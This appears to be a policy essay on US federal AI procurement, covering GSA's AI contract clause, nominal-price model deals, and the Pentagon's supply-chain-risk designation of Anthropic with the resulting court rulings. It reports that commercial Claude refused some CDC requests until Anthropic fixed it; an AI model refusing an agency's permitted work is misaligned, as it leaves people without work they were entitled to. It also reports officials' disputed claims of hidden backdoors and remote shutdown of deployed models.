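The September text, which several law firms call final, is strictly a class deviation. This lets GSA depart from its own regulations across a whole category of contracts before completing a formal rule. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reported that the clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its standing catalogue of negotiated contracts, on 6 November,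 according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). In mid-November, Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) still described the formal rulemaking as a separate process. GSA has promised another round of public comment, but contractors already have to comply.

### What companies asked for and what they got

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes the comments from Palantir, Nvidia and a contractors' association in some detail.

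Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. It argued that the agency had no authority to make a government-wide rule of this kind, and that the terms did not fit how companies sell commercial AI. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, also called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does.

Nvidia objected to how the June draft treated developers of open models. The draft passed duties down to developers, including those who publish a model for anyone to download and never see government data. These developers have no contract with the government and may be unable to comply, so Nvidia argued that the rule would keep open models out of federal contracts. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models,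 since anyone who runs one needs chips, but the problem it described was real.

Microsoft shared the concern about open and third-party models. It had joined Nvidia, Palantir, Google, OpenAI and more than 200 other companies in signing a July letter that urged the protection of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

The members of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement account for a significant share of sales through GSA contracts. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the coalition said its members feared that broad wording would discourage contractors from using AI at all. It added that a company running another developer's model cannot guarantee the model's neutrality or force the developer to reveal intermediate steps.

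GSA met Nvidia's main request, and subcontractors now take on duties only if they handle government data. The exception for open models is narrower than the July letter's signatories wanted, because a model counts as "fully open" only if its developer publishes the code and training data as well as the weights. Many developers of models that people call open publish only the weights. An American company that does this and doesn't handle government data probably loses little. The narrow exception matters more to a contractor that wants to build on an open-weight model from China, since the clause also directs contractors to maximise their use of systems developed and operated in the United States.

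The contractors' association also got much of what it wanted. The clause no longer covers a contractor's back-office AI or products in which an LLM is incidental. The required record of a model's steps only has to summarize what the system logs and does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

Palantir got the least. GSA did not withdraw the clause, and the main contractor stays responsible even when it does not control the underlying model, as Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explained. I find GSA's position easier to defend than Palantir allowed, 

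because the government can enforce a contract only against the company that signed it. Palantir's complaint still has force where a developer will not tell the contractor about a change or a security incident that the contractor must report.

The comment that most closely matched the final text came from Jessica Tillipman, who directs procurement law studies at George Washington University. At GSA's listening session in July, she proposed a three-part test for information that deserves protection: whether it exists because the government used the model, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this from the records together, even if no single record reveals it. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, noted that GSA's new definition of "government usage context" uses nearly the same criteria.

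Civil liberties groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had objected to the Unbiased AI Principles. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT welcomed the cut-down version but warned that an official could still use its wording on accuracy and objectivity to put political pressure on a vendor.

### Public comment and private advice

A match between a comment and a later draft is usually weak evidence of influence. Several groups asked for the same changes, and GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line account of its revisions. According to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026), the memo issuing the clause dates GSA's approval of the LLM section to July, but the contractors' association sent its comment on 3 August. The September text contains changes that the August comments requested, so GSA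 probably kept revising after that approval.

Even so, the public can check far more here than with Sacks's call to Trump about model testing. Palantir's comment has a name, a date and a full argument, and readers who know that Palantir runs other companies' models can take that into account. Nvidia could argue publicly for putting the duties elsewhere.

How an agency collects comments also affects who can read them. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explained that GSA released the March draft through the update process for its Schedule contracts, outside the usual rulemaking procedure. The contractors' association emailed its response to a GSA mailbox that spring. In August it filed its comments on a government website, where its competitors and critics could read them. The association published both letters itself, but a company could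 have kept an emailed letter private.

Public comment usually comes late, which is a serious weakness. By the time GSA asked for views, the executive order already required agencies to buy only models that follow the principles. Tillipman was relieved to see most of the wording go but acknowledged that GSA's options were limited while the order stood. Sacks and Rufo, by contrast, discussed what "woke" meant before there was a draft for anyone else to read. Advisers at that stage can help decide whether a requirement exists at all, while someone commenting a year later can mostly just narrow or clarify it.

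The number of comments is a poor guide to their effect. The Action Plan drew thousands of public comments, but it is hard to connect any of them to the sentence on ideological bias. GSA's commenters, about 75 in all, were responding to a specific text, so readers can at least compare what they asked for with what they got.

### Models for a dollar

A clause takes effect only when an agency buys something. In August 2025 GSA began offering agencies frontier models through OneGov, a programme in which it negotiates one price for the whole government. OpenAI charged $1 per agency for a year, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches for $1, Google charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents.

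GSA reached a separate agreement with each of these companies rather than having them compete for a single contract, and agencies could then choose among them. Normally, an agency placing a large order from GSA's catalogue has to consider several suppliers. Very small purchases are exempt, and the threshold in August 2025 was $10,000, so an agency could place a $1 order without asking other suppliers for quotes. The low price therefore removed one occasion when officials would have compared the models.

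A year of almost free use also affects later bargaining. Staff learn one system, write instructions for it and connect it to their files, so moving to a rival takes work even if the rival is slightly better or cheaper. The seller knows this when it negotiates with the agency after the offer ends.

Four days before Anthropic's offer was due to end on 31 October 2026, GSA announced new terms under which agencies would pay for what they use, at 40% off, with no minimum purchase. An agency whose yearly use would cost $1 million at list price now pays $600,000, after a year in which it paid about a dollar. According to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*, Anthropic said that civilian agencies' use of its models had grown about twentyfold in a year. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to a 27-month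 deal at 50% off. The two discounts do not show which company is cheaper, because their list prices differ and one model may need more computation than another for the same task.

GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.6 billion in savings. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what agencies would otherwise have bought. If GSA counts the list price of every free account, some of the savings are on software that no agency would have paid for.

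The government has some protection against being locked in to one supplier. Several companies sell comparable models, the new Anthropic deal has no minimum, and GSA negotiates for a very large customer. The clause also covers moving data to another supplier and deleting it when a contract ends. But thousands of employees would still have to change their habits, which is harder than moving files.

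### The Pentagon's four agreements

In June and July 2025, the Pentagon made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's award committed only about $2 million at the start. Built In's *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' Is Here, And It's About What You'd Expect* describes it as striking that the administration demanded objective models so soon after xAI had received one of these awards.

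OpenAI's and Anthropic's awards were made or described as prototype "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement regulations. The Pentagon must by law use competition for prototypes as far as practicable. If it does and the prototype succeeds, it can give the same company a production contract without another competition. Being one of the first few suppliers can therefore be worth much more than the first payment.

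It is unclear how much competition there was for the four places. A former Pentagon AI specialist told NBC News that officials had not been discussing xAI when he left in March 2025, which suggests that the company joined late. Musk was a special government employee until the end of May that year. These dates are a good reason to ask how the Pentagon chose xAI, but they are not evidence that Musk took part. xAI was also a plausible choice, since few American companies were making frontier models. The agreement with Anthropic later broke down over limits on how its model could be used.

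### Why the choice of model matters

If all these models gave much the same answers, the choice among them would mainly be about price and security. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models give similar answers when asked to identify what a policy document is about, a task that government staff might plausibly give them.

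The researchers used 91 AI policies and expert advice to develop a detailed scoring rubric with five dimensions: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and economic resilience. They then tested the results on 883 further documents. Each commercial model received the same rubric and instruction structure, and assessed all five dimensions.

xAI's Grok tended to put most of the weight on one. More than a third of the time it gave a single dimension over 80%, which left less than 20% for the other four together. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise that a policy had several aims. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi behaved more like Grok and often gave a dimension no weight at all.

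One of the documents was a Biden-era rule on which countries could obtain advanced American AI. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all treated it as a national security document when asked simply what it was about. When given the detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control. An official who relied on Grok for a summary might not learn about the audit requirements.

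The results do not show that Grok is biased in the executive order's sense, or even that it is wrong. Some policies have one main purpose, and a model that gives every purpose equal weight can exaggerate minor provisions. Carvão and colleagues could not tell whether the differences came from training, product design, hidden instructions or ordinary variation between runs. An update could shrink or widen them. The study measured how models sort documents and did not follow any agency's decisions.

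Their practical advice is modest and sensible. They recommend that agencies record which model and version they used, how they prompted it and what checks they made. GSA's clause helps a little by requiring contractors to report, within seven days, a material change that increases bias or makes a model less truthful. But a change that leads a model to overlook audit requirements might not obviously count as either.

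### Making contracts depend on a safety review

In the order on ideological bias, Trump said the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has an obligation to be careful about what it buys. Others can use the same distinction. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a much more demanding use of the government's buying power. CNA reported that the group asked the administration to screen new frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons development before the public could use them. A company would have to pass the review to be eligible for government contracts.

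The requirement would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI products. CAISI would lead the work on the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them.

Procurement is attractive mainly because the government can set conditions on its own purchases more easily than Congress can pass a general law. Agencies also have a direct interest, since a model that can help someone break into a power grid may be running inside their networks. And a company could refuse the review if it was willing to give up federal sales.

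That last feature is also a weakness, because companies with enough private customers could choose not to sell to the government and still release the unreviewed model to the public. The companies that agreed to sell at nominal prices presumably wanted more than the first year's revenue, so the threat of exclusion would have some influence on them. It would have less influence on a developer that has no plans to sell to agencies.

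Sacks has made a more general objection to vetting. Fortune, citing Politico, reported in May 2026 that he told Trump even voluntary testing could become a licensing system in practice and delay new models (Fortune, 2026). He also worried that a future administration could make it compulsory. He was discussing the White House's voluntary plan, but his objection applies more strongly to a review that decides who can win contracts. A company waiting for approval might fall months behind a competitor, and officials could delay a firm they disliked while claiming to be careful about safety.

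The proposal could address part of that objection by including published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Finding the staff would be harder. CAISI's budget for voluntary tests was already small, and mandatory review would mean more models, more disputes and more pressure to finish quickly. Reviewers would also have to decide what counts as passing, which is difficult when a model's skill at finding software flaws can help both attackers and the officials who defend government networks.

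The administration has not adopted the proposal and still relies on developers to submit their models voluntarily. GSA's clause is partly similar, since it lets the government test an LLM for safety and suspend its use, but only after an agency has bought it.

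## Excluding a supplier: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its two lawsuits against the Pentagon, lists several ordinary ways for a federal agency to stop buying from a supplier. The agency can end a contract for convenience, which requires only that doing so is in the government's interest, or for cause if the supplier has broken the terms. It can negotiate a change that removes a subcontractor, or refuse the next contract to a company it does not consider responsible. In extreme cases it can debar the company from federal contracts, normally after notice and a formal chance to object.

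In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it allows agencies to exclude the supplier. Congress created the power with foreign spies and saboteurs in mind, and the government is not known to have used it against an American company before.

### The contract and its two restrictions

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

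For a long time, nobody at the Pentagon treated these two limits as a danger. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they were in force when the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. They were also in force in July 2025, when the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, one of four it made with AI companies that summer. The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means to enforce them.

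The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to use lethal force without human control, since a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not account for how much AI can work out from large amounts of data about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the Pentagon's position general policy by ordering that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

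Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to March. The emails were courteous, but newspapers also covered the disagreement, and Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on both uses.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence needs. The second threat implied that national defence needed Claude, which the first treated as a hazard.

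Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The announcements and the paperwork

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

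Read literally, that last order went far beyond military work. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Amazon and Google are major Pentagon contractors and also provide the cloud computing Anthropic depends on. If Amazon and Google had obeyed the order, Anthropic could not have run its models for anyone.

Civilian agencies acted within hours. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury followed on Monday.

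The formal documents came after the announcements. Michael's risk memorandum is dated 2 March. On 3 March Hegseth signed determinations under two statutes, and Anthropic received the letters on 4 March. Earlier that day Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March (Anthropic's brief says 6 March) the Pentagon's chief information officer gave all its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the ban into contracts with other companies.

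### Two statutes

Hegseth relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which only the Pentagon can use, and 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law that other agencies can also use. The two statutes differ on whose behaviour counts as a risk and on what the supplier must be told beforehand.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
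| What the government can protect | National security systems | Information technology more broadly, including software and services |
| Who recommends exclusion | The acquisition under secretary and the chief information officer, using a risk assessment by the intelligence under secretary | The chief acquisition officer and the chief information officer, with a risk assessment |
| What the Secretary must find in writing | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
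| Advance notice to the supplier | None | Notice of the recommendation and normally its basis, then 30 days to respond |
| Effect of urgency | No notice period to skip | The Secretary can act before completing the steps, as far as an urgent national security interest requires |

Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would be inadequate. The role of the intelligence under secretary comes from the Pentagon's own regulations.

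The history of both laws suggests that Congress was mainly concerned with foreign threats. It wrote the first in 2010, when it worried that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. When it wrote the second in 2018, its examples were Kaspersky, a Russian software company, and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Endrias and Rozenshtein found one publicly reported use of either power before the Anthropic case. In September 2025, the director of national intelligence issued an order under the 2018 law against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. The order applied only to intelligence contracts.

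The wording of the later law, however, is broader than its history suggests. In its brief, Anthropic summarised section 4713 as covering the risk that "hostile actors" will interfere with a product, but the statute's term is "any person". Congress chose that term although the older law used the narrower "adversary".

Hegseth skipped the 30-day notice by invoking the exception for urgency, explaining in a single sentence that an urgent national security interest required immediate action. The letter to Anthropic did not mention the exception, and the company first saw the determination on 19 March, ten days after it had sued. The notice period would have ended in early April. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude until about the end of August, so it is hard to see why it could not wait a month for Anthropic's reply.

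### Who advised Hegseth

Both statutes require a Secretary to hear from officials before deciding. In this case, the Secretary announced the result on a Friday, and the officials wrote their advice the following Monday and Tuesday.

The joint recommendation came from the under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer. It rested on the four-page memorandum by Michael, who was then the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael later said his office had taken over AI assessments after reorganisations in 2025. But Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, saw no amended regulation and no sign that the intelligence official was unavailable.

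Judge Lin's order does not address Michael's personal finances. His role in the talks was enough to make his position awkward, because he had spent three months trying to get Anthropic to accept a term and then had to judge whether its refusal made it a threat. An intelligence official who had not been in those negotiations might have asked for better evidence.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden backdoors. He said the risk had grown during the talks, as Anthropic insisted on restrictive terms, demanded an approval role in operations, became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and questioned a use of Claude during active operations.

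Some of these claims looked much weaker once he had to explain them. He said the claim about an approval role referred to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Judge Lin described this as an offer to permit exceptions, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. The claim about questioning referred to a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the announcements that the company did not object to that use.

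The technical claim, that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, was weaker. Anthropic gave the court sworn, unrebutted evidence that a deployed Claude model is static and that the company cannot access it, change it or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it first. On 17 March Michael warned in a declaration that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

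Judge Lin describes only one piece of outside advice in the record, a "Due Diligence Preliminary Report" by a vendor she does not name. It is dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and in her view it provides no evidence of the supposed risks. The vendor apparently contributed little. The record cannot settle whether anyone else outside government, such as an investor or a rival company, urged the designation, because it consists of papers that the agencies compiled. A call like the one in which Sacks reportedly talked Trump out of an executive order would not appear in it.

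### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. Summary judgment is a ruling without trial on facts that neither side genuinely disputes.

She read section 3252 as covering covert acts by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly refused to accept a contract term. The government replied that the company's hostility made sabotage more likely, but it could not point to any act or plan that supported the prediction. If asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly made a supplier an adversary, the word would no longer limit the Secretary at all. She also found that Hegseth had failed to follow the law's procedures. He asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any.

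The constitutional question was closer. To prove that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against its speech, Anthropic had to show that the speech was protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without the speech, not just that it could have.

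The government answered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the trouble started only when it rejected the contract term. Judge Lin was not persuaded. Anthropic had kept the same restrictions for two years while officials praised its work, and Hegseth first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute had reached the press. In his post, he attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology". In his memorandum, Michael cited Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason to distrust it. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed, which implied that accepting the term on 27 February would not have removed the risk.

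The timing is weaker evidence than she suggested. The measures came the day after Amodei's public refusal, but Hegseth's deadline expired that same day, and he had said on 24 February what he would do when it did. A government that cared only about the contract might also have acted that afternoon. The wording of the posts and the memorandum is much harder to explain without the speech.

She also found a violation of due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes something away. A company that officials label a security risk and shut out of federal work should normally learn the reasons first and have a chance to answer. Hegseth relied on the assumption that Anthropic had access to deployed models, which the company could have corrected beforehand if it had been given that chance.

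The ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic was the easiest issue to decide. The government conceded that no statute authorised it but argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Judge Lin read his words literally and held the ban unlawful.

Anthropic did not win on every claim. It failed to show that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority by ordering agencies to stop using Claude, and some or all of its claims against several agencies failed because those agencies had done nothing or taken only interim steps. The judge also accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

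### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the same three judges rejected Anthropic's challenge, two to one.

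Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, based the decision on the word "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and in his view training a model to do that manipulates its design and operation. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

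This argument does not depend on Anthropic having a remote off switch, so the evidence that had discredited Michael's memorandum mattered less. Anthropic itself told the court that it can influence how its models behave before the Pentagon deploys them. In a small example from 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Nobody suggested malice, but Anthropic's training had still limited what the agency could do. Judge Lin answered such worries by saying that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to deploy it. Testing is more reassuring about refusals that testers think to look for than about how a model would handle an unusual request in the middle of a war.

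The court also accepted that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. According to the National Law Review, the court thought Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow and uncertain review of every system that used Claude. It doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic's reputation more than an ordinary termination for the same stated reasons would have, and noted that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. Judge Lin had given similar evidence of growth little weight because by then her injunction was limiting the damage.

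The majority held that a chance to object afterwards satisfied due process, given the government's need to act quickly. On free speech, it found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. The Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei's articles appeared, so the judges attributed the decision to the failed contract.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She relied on the familiar rule that a general phrase at the end of a statutory list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. She argued that "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should therefore mean deliberate subversion or deception. On the majority's reading, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith if officials disliked the restriction.

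The National Law Review illustrates her worry with examples. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and one that sends out updates could "manipulate" its own product. Many ordinary suppliers do both. The Secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no less severe measure would be enough, but those requirements would restrain him less if courts accepted a preference for ending the relationship entirely.

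Henderson's interpretation fits the examples Congress had before it in 2018, while the majority's fits the words Congress chose. "Any person" and "manipulate" suggest less hostility than "adversary" and "subvert", and they are surprisingly loose terms if lawmakers meant to reach only foreign saboteurs.

### Why both rulings can stand

The courts reviewed different decisions under different laws. Judge Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing her judgment on section 3252. Her court is in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bind it. The two rulings conflict little on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions and agreed that section 3252 requires hostile intent more clearly than section 4713 does.

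The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day and relied on the same memorandum for each, yet one court found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive and the other found no causal connection. The findings apply to separate orders, so both judgments can remain in force, but that does not explain how the same official could have had two different motives. The Ninth Circuit may have to address this in the government's appeal of Judge Lin's preliminary injunction, which was on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

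For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. It cannot forbid them to do other business with Anthropic, and civilian agencies can still buy from the company, as GSA did when it announced new terms for Claude in late October. The limit is less clear for contractors. The standard clause bars a designated product from use "as part of the performance of the contract", and the National Law Review asks whether that includes a payroll or personnel system that indirectly supports the work. A contractor that is unsure may drop Claude altogether, which would restore part of the wider ban without an order.

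On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing and reported no decision on the request and no settlement.

### Declining a contract and blacklisting a company

The government's strongest argument does not depend on Anthropic's motives. An officer who plans an operation around a model has to know that it will do the task, whatever the supplier's intentions. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government, made this argument in court and again in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argued that a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. On this view, decisions about war belong to officials who answer to voters.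 Endrias and Rozenshtein thought the designation unlawful, and Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they agreed that a supplier that can restrict uses during operations can be a single point of failure.

Ending Anthropic's contract would also have left Claude in products that other contractors sold to the Pentagon. Officials would have had to deal with those products one at a time, while a designation covers them all at once. Judge Lin observed that Michael never raised this point in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already address risky subcontractors. Covering those products is still the best practical reason for using something more than a termination notice.

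Anthropic replied that a buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can buy elsewhere. The company never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch to another supplier. Anthropic also argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the contract quietly and done the damage later, rather than publicly refusing to sign.

The government's behaviour supports that reply. Hegseth considered compelling Anthropic to supply the product that he later called a danger. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Endrias and Rozenshtein, American strikes on Iran used Anthropic's technology hours after Trump announced the ban. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos. The day after the designation, OpenAI announced a classified agreement with the Pentagon and claimed limits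 much like Anthropic's. That comparison is limited, because OpenAI's published terms may only restate existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change by itself.

The concern about reliability is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist that suppliers allow all lawful uses, and to buy from someone else if a supplier refuses. It may also justify keeping Claude out of the tools that contractors build for the military. But it does not justify ordering those contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers did not try to defend that order.

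The designation also affects what other suppliers will be willing to tell the government. In a brief to Judge Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage open discussion among the people who best understand how the technology could go wrong. Amodei was bargaining when he refused, but he was also passing on technical advice from the people who had trained Claude that the model was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself. An engineer at another company who reaches the same conclusion about her own model now has a reason not to have it raised in negotiations.

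## Consultants and contractors with a stake in what they recommend

Before it excluded Anthropic, the Pentagon obtained a due diligence report from a vendor that Judge Lin did not name. Nothing suggests that the vendor stood to gain from the outcome. But a firm that an agency pays to assess a supplier may also work for that supplier or a rival, and outsiders cannot check this without knowing which firm it is. Under US procurement law, a contractor has an organisational conflict of interest if its other business gives it a reason to advise badly or an unfair advantage in a competition. The conflict depends on the interests of the firm as a whole, so it can exist even if nobody working on the advice owns shares.

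### Three kinds of conflict

The conflict-of-interest rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchasing, and they cover nonprofits as well as companies. Lawyers usually distinguish three kinds of conflict, which Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules* lists as biased ground rules, unequal access to information and impaired objectivity. A Pentagon proposal in the Federal Register (2010) traced these categories to a 1995 decision, *Aetna Government Health Plans*.

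Biased ground rules arise when a contractor helps write the requirements for a contract that it will later bid on. A company asked to specify a chatbot might require a feature that only its own chatbot has. Under FAR's *Subpart 9.5*, a contractor that helps prepare the work statement for a competition (the description of what bidders must supply) normally may not supply the system or services itself. In one of the regulation's examples, a company designs a training curriculum that the agency puts in a request for proposals, so the company may not run the training. A consultancy that plans an agency's AI training would be in the same position.

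The exceptions could matter a great deal for frontier AI. A contractor can still supply the system if it is the only source, took part in the development and design work, or was one of several contractors that worked on the statement. Companies acting as industry representatives can also help refine specifications under official supervision. Because so few companies make frontier models, an agency that wants their help will often be able to use one of these exceptions. There is a reasonable case for them, since the firm that has done the most advanced work usually knows most about what is possible, but that firm also has an incentive to write specifications that describe its own model.

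Unequal access to information means that a contractor sees its rivals' secrets while working for the government and could use them in a later bid. An AI company's secrets might include its prices or the test results of an unreleased model. A contractor that sees such material while advising an agency must sign agreements with the companies that supplied it to protect it and use it only for the purpose they supplied it for. The contracting officer, the official responsible for the purchase, must obtain copies of the agreements.

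Impaired objectivity means that a contractor judges a product in which it has an interest. The FAR bars agencies from hiring a contractor to evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, without proper safeguards. The rule does not mention a business partner's offers, which are probably the more common problem for a consultancy. But the regulation also requires contracting officers to consider situations it does not list, and one of its two basic principles is to prevent conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment.

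In another of the regulation's examples, an agency hires a contractor to help process licence applications. The contractor should not advise any of the applicants during that work or for a reasonable time afterwards. If Congress made government contracts depend on a safety review, as Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed, a consultancy that helped run the review would have to stop advising the developers under review.

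Some advice falls outside these rules. The FAR does not govern "other transaction" agreements, which the Pentagon used with OpenAI and Anthropic, so officials have to write any conflict-of-interest terms into those agreements themselves. Unpaid informal advisers, such as Christopher Rufo, who advised on the definition of "woke", have no contract that could restrict their other work.

### What the rewriting of the FAR changed

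Very little has changed so far. In December 2022 Congress ordered the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, to update its definitions of the three conflicts and add examples. According to Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*, the order followed a public outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and the Food and Drug Administration at the same time. The council had tried to modernise the rules in 2011 but withdrew the attempt in 2021.

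The FAR Council published a new proposal in January 2025. It would require contractors to disclose conflicts of interest at several stages and reduce them through measures such as firewalls, separate organisations or the sale of a business, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Releases Revisions to Parts 3, 17, and 45*. The 2011 draft would have let agencies accept the risk of impaired objectivity without a formal waiver, one of the ideas that foreshadowed the new version, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025).

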